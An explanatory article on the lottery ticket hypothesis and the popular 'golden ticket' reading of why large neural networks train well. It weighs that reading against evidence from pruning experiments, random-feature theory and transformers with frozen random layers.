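# Neural networks as ensembles of random subnetworks: the golden ticket view of why large models work, and its limits

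## What the golden ticket view claims

The golden ticket view is an informal account of why large neural networks learn so well. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which are random before training. The view is that a large enough set of random weights already contains many small candidate models, a few of them useful by chance, and that training mainly finds and amplifies the useful ones. The nickname plays on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) to explain a puzzle about shrinking networks.

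Engineers often prune a trained network to reduce the memory and computation it uses. They delete the weights that seem to matter least, usually the smallest. Summarizing earlier work, Frankle and Carbin report that pruning can remove more than 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy. But if the pruned network is trained from the start with new random weights, it usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate, so the deleted weights seem to be necessary for training even though the finished network works without them.

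The gap does not always appear. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* reports that a network with randomly deleted connections, trained from scratch, catches up with the full network as both grow wider and deeper. A randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, even did better than the full version. Frankle and Carbin also confirmed a finding by Liu and colleagues that VGG-19, another image classifier, can lose up to 80% of its weights, be retrained from new random values and still match the original. The particular starting weights mattered only under heavier pruning. The gap is therefore most puzzling when the pruned network is very small for its task.

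### A network with ten hidden units

One of Frankle and Carbin's examples is a small network for the XOR task, in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input is either 0 or 1. The network has three layers, or rows of units. The two units in the bottom layer hold the inputs. Each unit in the middle, or hidden, layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, plus an adjustable constant that starts at zero. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The single unit at the top takes its own weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, adds a constant, and turns the result into an answer between 0 and 1.

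Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. One has a weight of +1 on the first input and −1 on the second, and the other has the reverse. The top unit adds their outputs and subtracts one half. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), one hidden unit outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, so the total is +½, which stands for the answer 1. For (0, 0) and (1, 1), both hidden units output 0, so the total is −½, which stands for the answer 0.

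In practice, a program draws each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. These starting weights are the network's initialization. The program then trains the network by gradient descent. It computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on known examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a single weight *w*, the step is *w* ← *w* − η ∂L/∂*w*, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Frankle and Carbin ran 10,000 such steps on each XOR network. Larger networks normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these derivatives from a small random batch of examples at each step.

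Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 XOR networks at each of several widths, where width is the number of units in a layer. The share that learned to separate the two answers correctly rose from 49.1% with two hidden units to 98.5% with ten. A ten-unit network is overparameterized, meaning that it has more weights than the task needs in principle, but the extra weights doubled the success rate.

A subnetwork is a network with some of its connections set to zero. Lange (2020), in the survey *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, describes this as multiplying the weights, entry by entry, by a binary mask, a list of ones and zeros that records which connections stay. With θ for the weights and *m* for the mask, the subnetwork is *m* ⊙ θ. The ten-unit XOR network has thirty connections, twenty into the hidden layer and ten out of it, so it has 2³⁰ possible masks, a little over a billion. If we keep or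 remove only whole hidden units, there are 45 ways to keep two out of ten. Either way, the subnetworks overlap heavily. For example, each hidden unit belongs to nine of the 45 pairs and has the same weights in all of them.

### Four claims in one picture

People tend to state the golden ticket view in one breath, but it contains four claims, and different experiments bear on each.

The stock claim is that a large random network contains useful parts before any training. Suppose a hidden unit in the XOR network starts with weights of +0.12 and −0.09. It responds to (1, 0), doesn't respond to (0, 1), and barely responds to (1, 1), so by chance it weakly does half of the job. "Useful" can mean two things here, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A part may perform well without training once it is cut out of the network, or it may only be a good starting point for training. If a thorough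 search of large random networks found no part that performed better than chance, that would count against the stock claim in the first, stronger sense. So would a classifier that did no better when given random hidden units than when given the raw inputs.

The selection claim is that training mainly picks among those parts, with the upper layers doing the picking. For a network with one hidden layer, the output before the final squashing is

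f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

leaving out the constants, where wⱼ are the weights into hidden unit *j*, φ keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, and aⱼ is the weight that the top unit gives to unit *j*. If the selection claim holds, the aⱼ do most of the changing: they grow for lucky units and shrink for the rest, while the wⱼ stay close to their starting values. The obvious test is to freeze the lower layers at their random values and train only the top. A large loss of accuracy, compared with training everything at the same width, would count against selection. So would hidden units that after training respond to patterns to which no unit responded at the start.

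The ensemble claim is about the finished network: its output combines many partly independent submodels. An ensemble in the ordinary sense is a set of separate models whose users average the outputs or take a vote. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. If each of K models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

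ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

With uncorrelated errors this shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With identical errors, ρ = 1, averaging gains nothing.

Every network with a hidden layer adds up the contributions of its units, so a sum alone does not make an ensemble. In the two-unit XOR solution, one unit detects (1, 0) and the other detects (0, 1). They divide the labour, so neither can do XOR alone and deleting either one ruins the result. A ten-unit network with five copies of the pair, each contributing a fifth of the total, would be different, because each pair does the whole task and the network still answers correctly after losing any one pair. Exact copies would make the same mistakes, however, so their average would be no more accurate than one pair. A trained network would therefore be evidence against the ensemble claim if it failed when an experimenter removed one small part, or if its parts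 all made errors on the same examples.

The golden ticket view claims that larger networks do better because they contain more candidate subnetworks. For example, the hand-built solution to XOR uses hidden units with the sign patterns (+, −) and (−, +). Random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, so a hidden unit has a one in four chance of starting with each pattern. The chance that a network with *k* hidden units starts with at least one of each is 1 − 2(¾)ᵏ + (½)ᵏ. Here is that chance beside the success rates that Frankle and Carbin measured after training. Zero loss, the stricter standard, requires answers of exactly 0 or 1.

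| Hidden units | Chance of both sign patterns at the start | Correct separation after training | Zero loss after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 43.0% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 66.0% | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 80.4% | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The chance of a lucky start stays within about twelve percentage points of the zero-loss rate at every width, a pattern that makes the scale claim attractive. But in the narrow networks it falls far short of the rate of correct separation. One two-unit network in eight starts with the lucky pair, while about one in two ends up with the right boundary. Either other random starts are lucky too, or gradient descent built something that was not there at the start. Even for a task with four data points, we cannot tell which from success rates alone.

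*The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) reports two findings from experiments on small networks that count more directly against the scale claim. A network that contains a winning candidate can fail once it gains extra units, and the success rate rises with width at a quite different pace from the number of candidates.

The selection and scale claims both depend on the stock claim, since training cannot select candidates that do not exist, and size cannot multiply them. Otherwise, the four claims are independent. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found a subnetwork inside a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that, with its weights unchanged, performs as well as a smaller trained network. This strongly supports the stock claim but leaves the selection claim open, because they found the subnetwork with a purpose-built search, whereas ordinary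 gradient descent can change every weight and may work differently.

Selection could also occur without an ensemble. Training might put all of the upper layer's weight on one candidate, as the image of a lottery with a single winner suggests. An ensemble could also form without selection, if training reshaped every hidden unit beyond recognition but still produced several redundant solutions whose errors partly cancel. The scale claim could fail even if the other three hold, because width might help for some unrelated reason. Martinelli and colleagues propose one such reason, that each added unit gives gradient descent new directions in which to leave a poor solution.

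### The hypothesis and the conjecture

In their main experiment, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained the remaining subnetwork on its own. This small subnetwork often learned as well as the full network had. They called a subnetwork that did so a winning ticket.

The conclusion drawn from this changed between versions of the paper. In the 2018 version, the lottery ticket hypothesis is itself a causal claim that training succeeds if one of the network's subnetworks has starting weights from which it could learn the task alone, to high accuracy and at least as fast as the full network. According to that version, when a large network trains well, it is "because one of these subnetworks lucked into an initialization amenable to optimization". It also compares training an oversized network to buying many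 lottery tickets.

The final version, published in 2019, has a more modest hypothesis, which is only that a suitable subnetwork exists. Take a dense network, meaning one with all its connections, and give it random starting weights θ₀. Suppose that after *j* steps of training it reaches test accuracy *a*, the share of examples not used in training that it gets right. The hypothesis is that there is a mask *m*, keeping only a small share of the weights, such that the subnetwork *m* ⊙ θ₀, trained on its own, reaches an accuracy of at least *a* in at most *j* steps. Frankle and Carbin tested this on several image classifiers, and many later groups have found winning tickets in other settings.

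Frankle and Carbin keep the causal claim in the final version but now call it an "untested conjecture": SGD finds a group of weights that happen to have good starting values and trains them. They add that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might be winning tickets. In their discussion section they repeat that they "conjecture (but do not empirically show)" it. The lottery ticket conjecture is thus close to a combination of the selection and scale claims, though it leaves room for a good deal of ordinary learning, since SGD still trains the chosen weights.

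Evidence for the hypothesis does not carry over to the conjecture. The experiment shows that a certain subnetwork can learn the task after the other weights are removed. It does not show that the full network succeeded because of that subnetwork, or that the same weights played the same role while thousands of others were changing around them. Frankle and Carbin also found that a winning ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights do, so the ticket does not start out close to its trained state. The hypothesis therefore supports the stock claim only in the weaker sense that a useful subnetwork is a good starting point for training.

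### How the conjecture became an explanation

The popular reading took hold early. In a May 2018 blog post, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár recommended the paper and wrote that "fat networks have exponentially more component subnetworks", so starting from a fatter one raises the chance of holding a winning ticket. This was a fair summary of the version then in circulation. Huszár also asked whether the procedure would find the same ticket each time. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) found that each training run produced a different ticket and that the tickets overlapped no more than chance would predict, so if golden tickets exist, a network holds many of them.

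In 2019, after the causal claim had become a conjecture, Carbin still told MIT News that a large network is "like buying a big bag of tickets". *Life Is Easier for Big Networks*, a 2020 newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presented the scale claim as the hypothesis itself and did not mention a conjecture.

The selection claim became prominent on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo asked there whether the hypothesis gave a reason to expect networks to keep improving with size. In Kokotajlo's description, which Martinelli and colleagues quote, a random network contains a subnetwork "already decent at the task", and training reinforces it while damping the others. This is a stronger claim than any in Frankle and Carbin, where the ticket is trainable but need not perform well before training. Kokotajlo later edited the post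 to express doubts about this reading, but it persisted. LessWrong's reference entry, *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, last edited in November 2021, defines the hypothesis as the claim that networks get most of their performance from subnetworks already present at initialization.

Alex Flint's 2021 post on the same forum added the idea of an ensemble. Flint describes the hypothesis as a view of a network as "an ensemble of a huge number of sparse subnetworks". In this account, some subnetworks have starting weights that make them easy to train, and the optimizer in effect identifies and trains these, gives them more influence, and reduces the influence of the others. This is nearly the whole golden ticket view. But Flint uses "ensemble" more loosely than statisticians do. The subnetworks share their weights and are only different ways of dividing up one network, so nothing guarantees that their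 errors differ enough for averaging to help.

A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a more precise link between ensembles and size. It reports that wider networks contain more lottery tickets on average and combine them, which reduces the variance of the output. The researchers use this to explain why, on their task, the loss fell in proportion to 1/N for a network of size N. These "tickets" are parts that the researchers found by examining the insides of trained networks, not subnetworks picked out at initialization.

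Martinelli and colleagues at EPFL have gathered the largest collection of such statements, with 40 quotations. They began with the 3,788 papers that Semantic Scholar listed in November 2025 as citing Frankle and Carbin, of which 2,503 had a freely available preprint. A program then slid a 100-word window over each text and kept the passages that contained at least one word from each of three lists, which covered large size ("wide", "bigger"), subnetworks ("ticket", "subset") and success ("train", "solution"). This left 3,049 passages from 931 papers. A language model cut these to 188 sentences, and the researchers chose among them by hand, adding examples from their own reading and from web searches with language models.

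The result is 29 quotations from research papers, four of them by Frankle and Carbin themselves, and 11 from blogs, lecture slides and Wikipedia. None of them contains the phrase "golden ticket". Martinelli and colleagues tag 17 as "scaling", the idea that the chance of success grows with the number of subnetworks. They tag eight as "sufficiency", the idea that one winning subnetwork is enough for the whole network to succeed, and only three as "independence", the idea that what happens to a subnetwork does not depend on the rest of the network. A few of the quotations present the explanation as established. One 2024 paper on vision models describes it as "supported by subsequent empirical and theoretical work".

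The researchers went looking for this use of the metaphor and picked the examples by hand, so the collection cannot show how common the belief is. The examples do show that the explanation reached well beyond forums, into university teaching and a 2026 paper in *Nature* on models of the visual cortex. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary is partly to blame, because words like "lottery" and "winning" imply the conjecture as well as the finding. They suggest that "trainable subnetworks hypothesis" would have been a neutral name. The change of wording in the original paper probably contributed too. Readers who met the hypothesis in 2018 and took it for a causal explanation of why large networks train well had understood it correctly, and they could easily have missed the later change.

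## Networks whose lower layers stay random

The most literal version of the golden ticket view is a network whose lower layers keep their random weights for good, so that only the top layer learns. With one hidden layer, the formula is the same as before,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x),

but training may change only the aⱼ. Researchers call the outputs of the frozen units random features, and the trained top layer a readout. Such a network can only reweight parts that existed before training, so its successes support the stock claim and its failures mark tasks for which selection is not enough.

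### XOR with a frozen hidden layer

Suppose the random draw for an XOR network with four hidden units gives the incoming weights in the first column below, and the hidden units' constants stay at zero. The middle columns show each unit's output for three of the four inputs. Every unit outputs 0 for the fourth input, (0, 0).

| Incoming weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Trained output weight |
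|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.5, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | +3.5 |
| (−0.2, +1.0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +3.0 |
| (+0.3, +0.8) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| (−0.6, −0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | any value |

None of these units computes XOR, but their sum does when weighted by the last column. For (1, 0) the sum is 3.5 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.3 = 1, for (0, 1) it is 3 × 1 − 2.5 × 0.8 = 1, and for (1, 1) it is 0.35 + 2.4 − 2.75 = 0. The third unit responds most strongly to (1, 1), where XOR is 0, and it is useful because the readout subtracts its output. The fourth unit outputs 0 for every input, so its weight makes no difference.

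Finding the output weights is easy. Here it means solving three linear equations. In larger problems, the squared error is a convex function of the aⱼ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

Weighting the units is more flexible than selecting some of them. If we could only keep or delete units, and each kept unit had a weight of +1, no subset of these four would work. For example, the first two together output 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1), so any boundary that puts (1, 0) on the correct side puts (1, 1) on the wrong one.

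Freezing the hidden layer also helps show whether training on XOR found lucky units or built them, which the success rates alone left open. A two-unit network with a frozen hidden layer can separate the answers only if one unit has the sign pattern (+, −) and the other has (−, +). Two (+, −) units, for example, both output 0 for (0, 1), so no readout can tell that input from (0, 0). Only one random start in eight contains the required pair, yet about half of Frankle and Carbin's fully trained two-unit networks succeeded. In most of those successes, gradient descent must have changed what the hidden units respond to, which researchers call feature learning. In wider networks, the readout can separate the answers without that pair, for example by using one (+, −) unit and two (+, +) units.

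### From the perceptron to random features

The design dates from Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958), which proposed a learning machine as a model of how the brain stores information. Random connections carried signals from the machine's sensors to a layer of "association units", and learning adjusted only the weights from those units to the output.

Random features returned half a century later as a way to save computation. Kernel machines, a leading method at the time, classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples, measured by a function k(x, y) called a kernel. Training one on half a million examples could take days. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) replaced the comparisons with features such as √2 cos(ω · x + b), where ω and b are random. If ω is drawn from a suitable distribution, the product of this feature's values at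 x and y equals k(x, y) on average. A simple readout on many such features therefore behaves much like the kernel machine.

On a census dataset with 32,000 examples, a model using 500 random directions had an error rate of 14.9% after nine seconds of training. An exact kernel machine took seven minutes and had an error rate of 15.1%. On a much larger forest-cover dataset, however, 5,000 random directions gave an error rate of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht attribute this gap to the task, on which memorizing individual examples works better than interpolating smoothly between them. A different kind of random feature, which records the cell of a randomly placed grid that an input falls into, matched the exact method's 2.2%.

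Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), dropped the kernel and allowed almost any random feature. It contains a guarantee for a readout trained on *m* examples with K features drawn from a distribution p(w). With high probability, its expected loss exceeds the best possible loss within a certain class of functions by at most an amount proportional to

C (1/√m + 1/√K).

The class consists of all functions of the form ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw with |α(w)| ≤ C p(w). The target therefore can't have large coefficients on features that the random draw rarely produces unless C is large, and a larger C requires more features.

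The same paper compares the random method with Adaboost, an algorithm that searches for a good feature at each step. The random method needed more features to reach similar accuracy, but it was 10 to 1,000 times faster because it skipped the search. So for small problems with well-chosen features, having many random candidates can be an acceptable substitute for feature learning.

### The cost of a single neuron

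Networks whose lower layers stay random can need too many features to be practical. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied how many random features it takes to imitate one neuron. They begin with a linear target, w\* · x, where x has *d* coordinates and w\* has length 1. If the features are also linear, with random directions, and there are at most *d*/2 of them, then the expected squared error is almost certainly at least ¼, whatever the output weights. The readout can only produce linear combinations of the random directions, and w\* is unlikely to lie close to any such combination. This requirement is mild, since *d* features are enough.

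The cost becomes exponential when the target is a ReLU neuron, which is the standard name for the kind of unit in the XOR network. The theorem has the following conditions:

- Each coordinate of the input x comes independently from a standard bell curve, and *d* is larger than some fixed constant.
- The target is max(0, w\* · x + b\*), where w\* has length d³. The bound holds for every such w\*, with a suitable constant b\* no larger than 6d⁴ + 1 in size.
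- The features have the form fⱼ(Wx), where W is a matrix whose rows are random directions. The functions fⱼ can be almost anything, including deep networks, as long as their typical output stays below a bound that itself grows exponentially with *d*.

Suppose that a weighted sum of *r* such features has an expected squared error of at most 1/50. Then, except with exponentially small probability,

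r · maxⱼ |aⱼ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴),

where *c* is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must be exponential in the input dimension, and gradient descent cannot efficiently train a network of either kind. By contrast, it easily learns such a target when it can adjust the weights of a single ReLU neuron directly. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the bound holds for the number of features alone. They also prove a version for features of any form, but that version guarantees only that some particular w\* is hard.

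The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction but have different constants, forming a zigzag that rises and falls many times along that direction. In high dimensions, a zigzag in a random direction is almost uncorrelated with any function chosen beforehand, and the average squared correlation shrinks exponentially with *d*. Random features are chosen without reference to the zigzag's direction, so a sum of them can match it only with exponentially many terms or enormous weights. If a sum of relatively few features with moderate weights could approximate each neuron in the zigzag, adding those sums would approximate the zigzag too. At least one of the neurons must therefore also require exponentially many features or enormous weights.

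An error of 1/50 is a strict standard here, because with a w\* of length d³, w\* · x typically varies by about d³. For a neuron whose weights have length 1, the same argument excludes only errors below roughly 1/(50d³). Random features might still give a rough approximation, and Yehudai and Shamir prove that they can capture polynomials of low degree. But the theorem rules out random features as a general explanation of what neural networks learn. This matters because several well-known proofs that very wide networks can be trained rely on the hidden weights barely moving.

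Selecting whole units has the same limit as weighting them. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) considered a network with one hidden layer in which all the weights are random and the only choice is whether to keep or delete each hidden unit. They proved that if *k* random features with trained output weights can reach a low loss, then a random network whose width is polynomial in *k* and the required precision almost certainly contains a subset of units that does as well, once its output is rescaled by a single factor. Roughly, a wide network contains many near-copies of each useful unit, and keeping the copies with suitable output weights approximates training those weights. Conversely, training the output weights can match any selection of units, because deleting a unit is the same as setting its output weight to zero.

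So choosing among whole random units can match a trained readout, though it may need many more candidates. Like a trained readout, it cannot efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron. Deleting individual connections is more powerful because it changes what a unit responds to. If we delete the connection with weight −0.4 from the first unit in the XOR example, the unit responds to (1, 1) as strongly as to (1, 0). Malach and colleagues show that such pruning can approximate a ReLU neuron efficiently if the inputs are bounded.

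### Training only the scales and shifts

A practical image classifier has dozens of layers, and all of them can use random features. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* on ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. Each channel in a ResNet corresponds to a hidden unit. It slides a small grid of weights across the image and outputs a map of where it responds. Batch normalization then brings the channel's values to a common scale, giving *z*, and computes γz + β, where the multiplier γ and the shift β are trainable numbers for that channel. The researchers trained only γ and β, and froze everything else, including the output layer, at its random starting values.

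On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5% accuracy in this way, with under half a percent of its parameters trained. Full training gave 93.3%, and guessing gives 10%. Accuracy rose with depth, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy to 73%. The scale claim would predict these gains, but larger networks also have more trainable parameters, two for each added channel.

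The number of trainable parameters only partly explains the result. When the researchers trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of γ and β, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17 to 21 percentage points. They had to train between 8 and 16 such weights per channel to match the accuracy from training γ and β. Scaling and shifting whole random features helped more than making small changes to the features themselves.

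ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was harder. With only its scales and shifts trained, the best network, which had 200 layers, placed the correct class among its top five guesses 32% of the time. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57%. But training the output layer alone, with the scales and shifts frozen, gave 2.7%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The literal version of the golden ticket view therefore failed almost completely in this deep network. The random layers contained useful features, but the output layer could not use them without adjustments to every layer below.

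Some of those adjustments amounted to selecting among the random features. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales ended up within 0.01 of zero, and in a 101-layer ImageNet network 33% did. Setting these scales to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy, so the network had in effect switched those channels off. When the researchers trained all the parameters, only 4% and 5% of the scales, respectively, were that small.

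Even with frozen weights, training does more than select channels. The scales and shifts act before φ, so a shift changes how strong a pattern must be for the channel to respond. Each layer also feeds the next, so rescaling the lower channels changes what the higher ones respond to. Frankle and colleagues' networks therefore had more freedom than the formula at the start of this section allows.

### Transformers with a random middle

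Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token, such as a word or digit, into a list of numbers called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer contains attention, which passes information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. An output layer called the unembedding turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Zhong and Andreas froze the stack at random values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding.

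The experiments tested two-layer models on four tasks. The models had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199, find the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, add two ten-digit numbers, and judge whether a string of parentheses was balanced. The table gives median accuracy over ten random initializations.

| Task | Embeddings and output layer trained, width 1,024 | Only the output layer trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and output layer trained, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 |
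|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

The first column is strong evidence for the stock claim, since a wide random stack can do all four tasks once its inputs and outputs are encoded the right way. At width 16, the random stacks did worse than fully trained ones on every task, so random parts need much more width to match them. The second column shows the literal version, with only the top trained, which fell short on every task. On addition modulo 199, the readout memorized almost half of the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

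The lowest layer mattered more here than the upper layers, which, according to the selection claim, do the selecting. Training only the embeddings, with the output layer frozen, gave 100% accuracy on three of the four tasks. In modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers around a circle, as they do in fully trained models. Training had produced an encoding of the inputs that the random layers happen to turn into the right answer.

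Training picked out a small share of the directions available in the network, each a mixture of all the units, rather than a subnetwork. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. In the first layer for modular addition, the ten most variable directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in the layer's outputs, while the ten most variable units accounted for 3.3%. If only a few units carried out the computation, they would account for most of the variation.

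This explains fairly well where random transformers fail. When Zhong and Andreas trained them to imitate small transformers of increasing width, errors rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 32, so they seem unable to perform computations that need many directions at once. They did even worse at memorization. Given a table that assigned random values to 262,144 pairs of integers, a random transformer of width 128 learned 4.5% of the entries, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one.

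Modeling language requires both kinds of ability. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 under full training. The random model had about 10 million trainable parameters and did about as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Using four random layers instead of two increased the loss.

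### Freezing attention or the MLPs

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found that a random transformer's accuracy on ten-digit addition fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. They traced the drop to the outputs for different tokens, which become more alike with each random layer until the output layer can barely tell them apart. Extra layers therefore supply more random parts but also destroy information that the useful parts need.

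Dong and colleagues froze one component at a time and trained the rest. In one model they froze the query and key weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other position in attention. In another they fixed the whole attention pattern at random, so it no longer depended on the input, and in a third they froze the MLPs. The retrieval task is a version of finding the value that followed a marker, and a lower loss is better.

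| What stays random | Loss on Wikipedia text | Retrieval | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.78 | 100% | 100% |
| Query and key weights | 3.07 | 97% | 69% |
| The whole attention pattern | 3.73 | 11% | 67% |
| MLPs | – | 100% | 19% |

Keeping the query and key weights random reduced performance on text and retrieval surprisingly little. However, these weights made up only about 8% of the parameters in the memorization model, and the trained parts around them still controlled their inputs. The attention pattern could therefore adapt, and the model even developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When the researchers fixed the attention pattern itself, retrieval performance dropped sharply. Freezing the MLPs hurt memorization most, which is consistent with the weak result of the fully random transformers.

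A small loss from freezing a component can also mean that ordinary training makes poor use of it. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing all attention weights made little difference to transformers trained from scratch on most of its classification tasks, while freezing the MLPs as well usually lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that training on labels alone teaches attention very little in these settings. If so, random attention can nearly match trained attention without being very useful itself.

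*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen random layers with six frozen trained layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google. Both stacks have the same width and number of attention heads. On one task with yes-or-no predictions, the random stack's loss was still no better than a coin flip's after 50,000 training steps. On copying and addition, it learned something, but its loss levelled off above that of the Gemma layers. It also did worse than a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, with a matching number of parameters.

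## Subnetworks that train well on their own

The networks with frozen layers kept every connection, and most of their weights never changed. Frankle and Carbin instead found winning tickets by deleting most of the connections and training all the remaining weights. Their results are therefore relevant to the stock claim only in its weaker sense, as a claim about starting points.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

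The search method in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network fully.
3. Delete a fixed share of the surviving weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset every other weight to its saved value. If *m* is the mask so far, this gives the subnetwork *m* ⊙ θ₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time to see how well it learns.

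The method keeps or removes each weight based on its magnitude at the end of training. For example, a weight that starts at 0.02 and ends at −0.9 is kept and reset to 0.02, while one that starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.01 is removed. The method therefore cannot find a ticket without first training the full network.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the fraction left after *n* rounds is 0.8ⁿ, or 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. Pruning all at once takes much less computation and also produces winning tickets, but repeated pruning produces smaller ones.

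### Results in small networks

Lenet, the smallest image classifier that Frankle and Carbin tested, has 266,000 weights and learns to read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. With 21.1% of its weights, it learned faster than the full network and was slightly more accurate. With 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it did about as well as the full network. Three convolutional networks, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, gained more from pruning. In the table, a network is faster if its loss on held-out examples stops falling after fewer training steps, and the percentages in brackets are the share of weights left.

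| Network | Weights | Largest gain in speed | Largest gain in accuracy (points) | Smallest size that matches the full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 1.6× (21%) | 0.3 (13.5%) | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5× (8.8%) | 3.4 (4.6%) | about 2% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5× (9.2%) | 3.5 (11.1%) | about 2% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5× (15.1%) | 3.3 (26.4%) | about 2% |

To test whether the pattern of connections alone could explain these results, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask and drew new random starting weights. The redrawn versions of Lenet learned more slowly the more heavily they were pruned. Their accuracy fell below the full network's at 21.1% of the weights, while the tickets' accuracy didn't do so until 2.9%. At 21%, a ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.5 times sooner than the redrawn versions and was half a percentage point more accurate,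 which is a substantial difference for a network that is right about 98% of the time.

The mask does have some value on its own. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, moderately pruned networks with new random weights were as accurate as the full network or slightly more so. With heavier pruning this advantage disappeared, and the networks needed their original starting weights to maintain accuracy.

### Deeper networks

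With their usual training settings, VGG-19 and a 20-layer ResNet yielded no winning tickets, and the pruned networks did no better with their original starting weights than with new ones. The step size η was too large. When Frankle and Carbin made it a tenth as large, the original weights helped again, but the ResNet's best tickets were less accurate than the full network trained with the usual steps. Warmup, which starts with tiny steps and gradually lengthens them, worked better. It produced winning tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights in VGG-19 and 11.8% in the ResNet, although the ResNet still needed a smaller maximum step than usual.

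So whether a subnetwork is a good starting point depends on the training procedure as well as its weights. The same random weights can contain a ticket under one training schedule and apparently none under another.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) confirmed the failures with standard settings and also found them in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two large networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on test images after heavy pruning.

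| Network | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.2% |

Only LeNet had a winning ticket. In the other four networks, the original starting weights improved results by at most a few tenths of a point.

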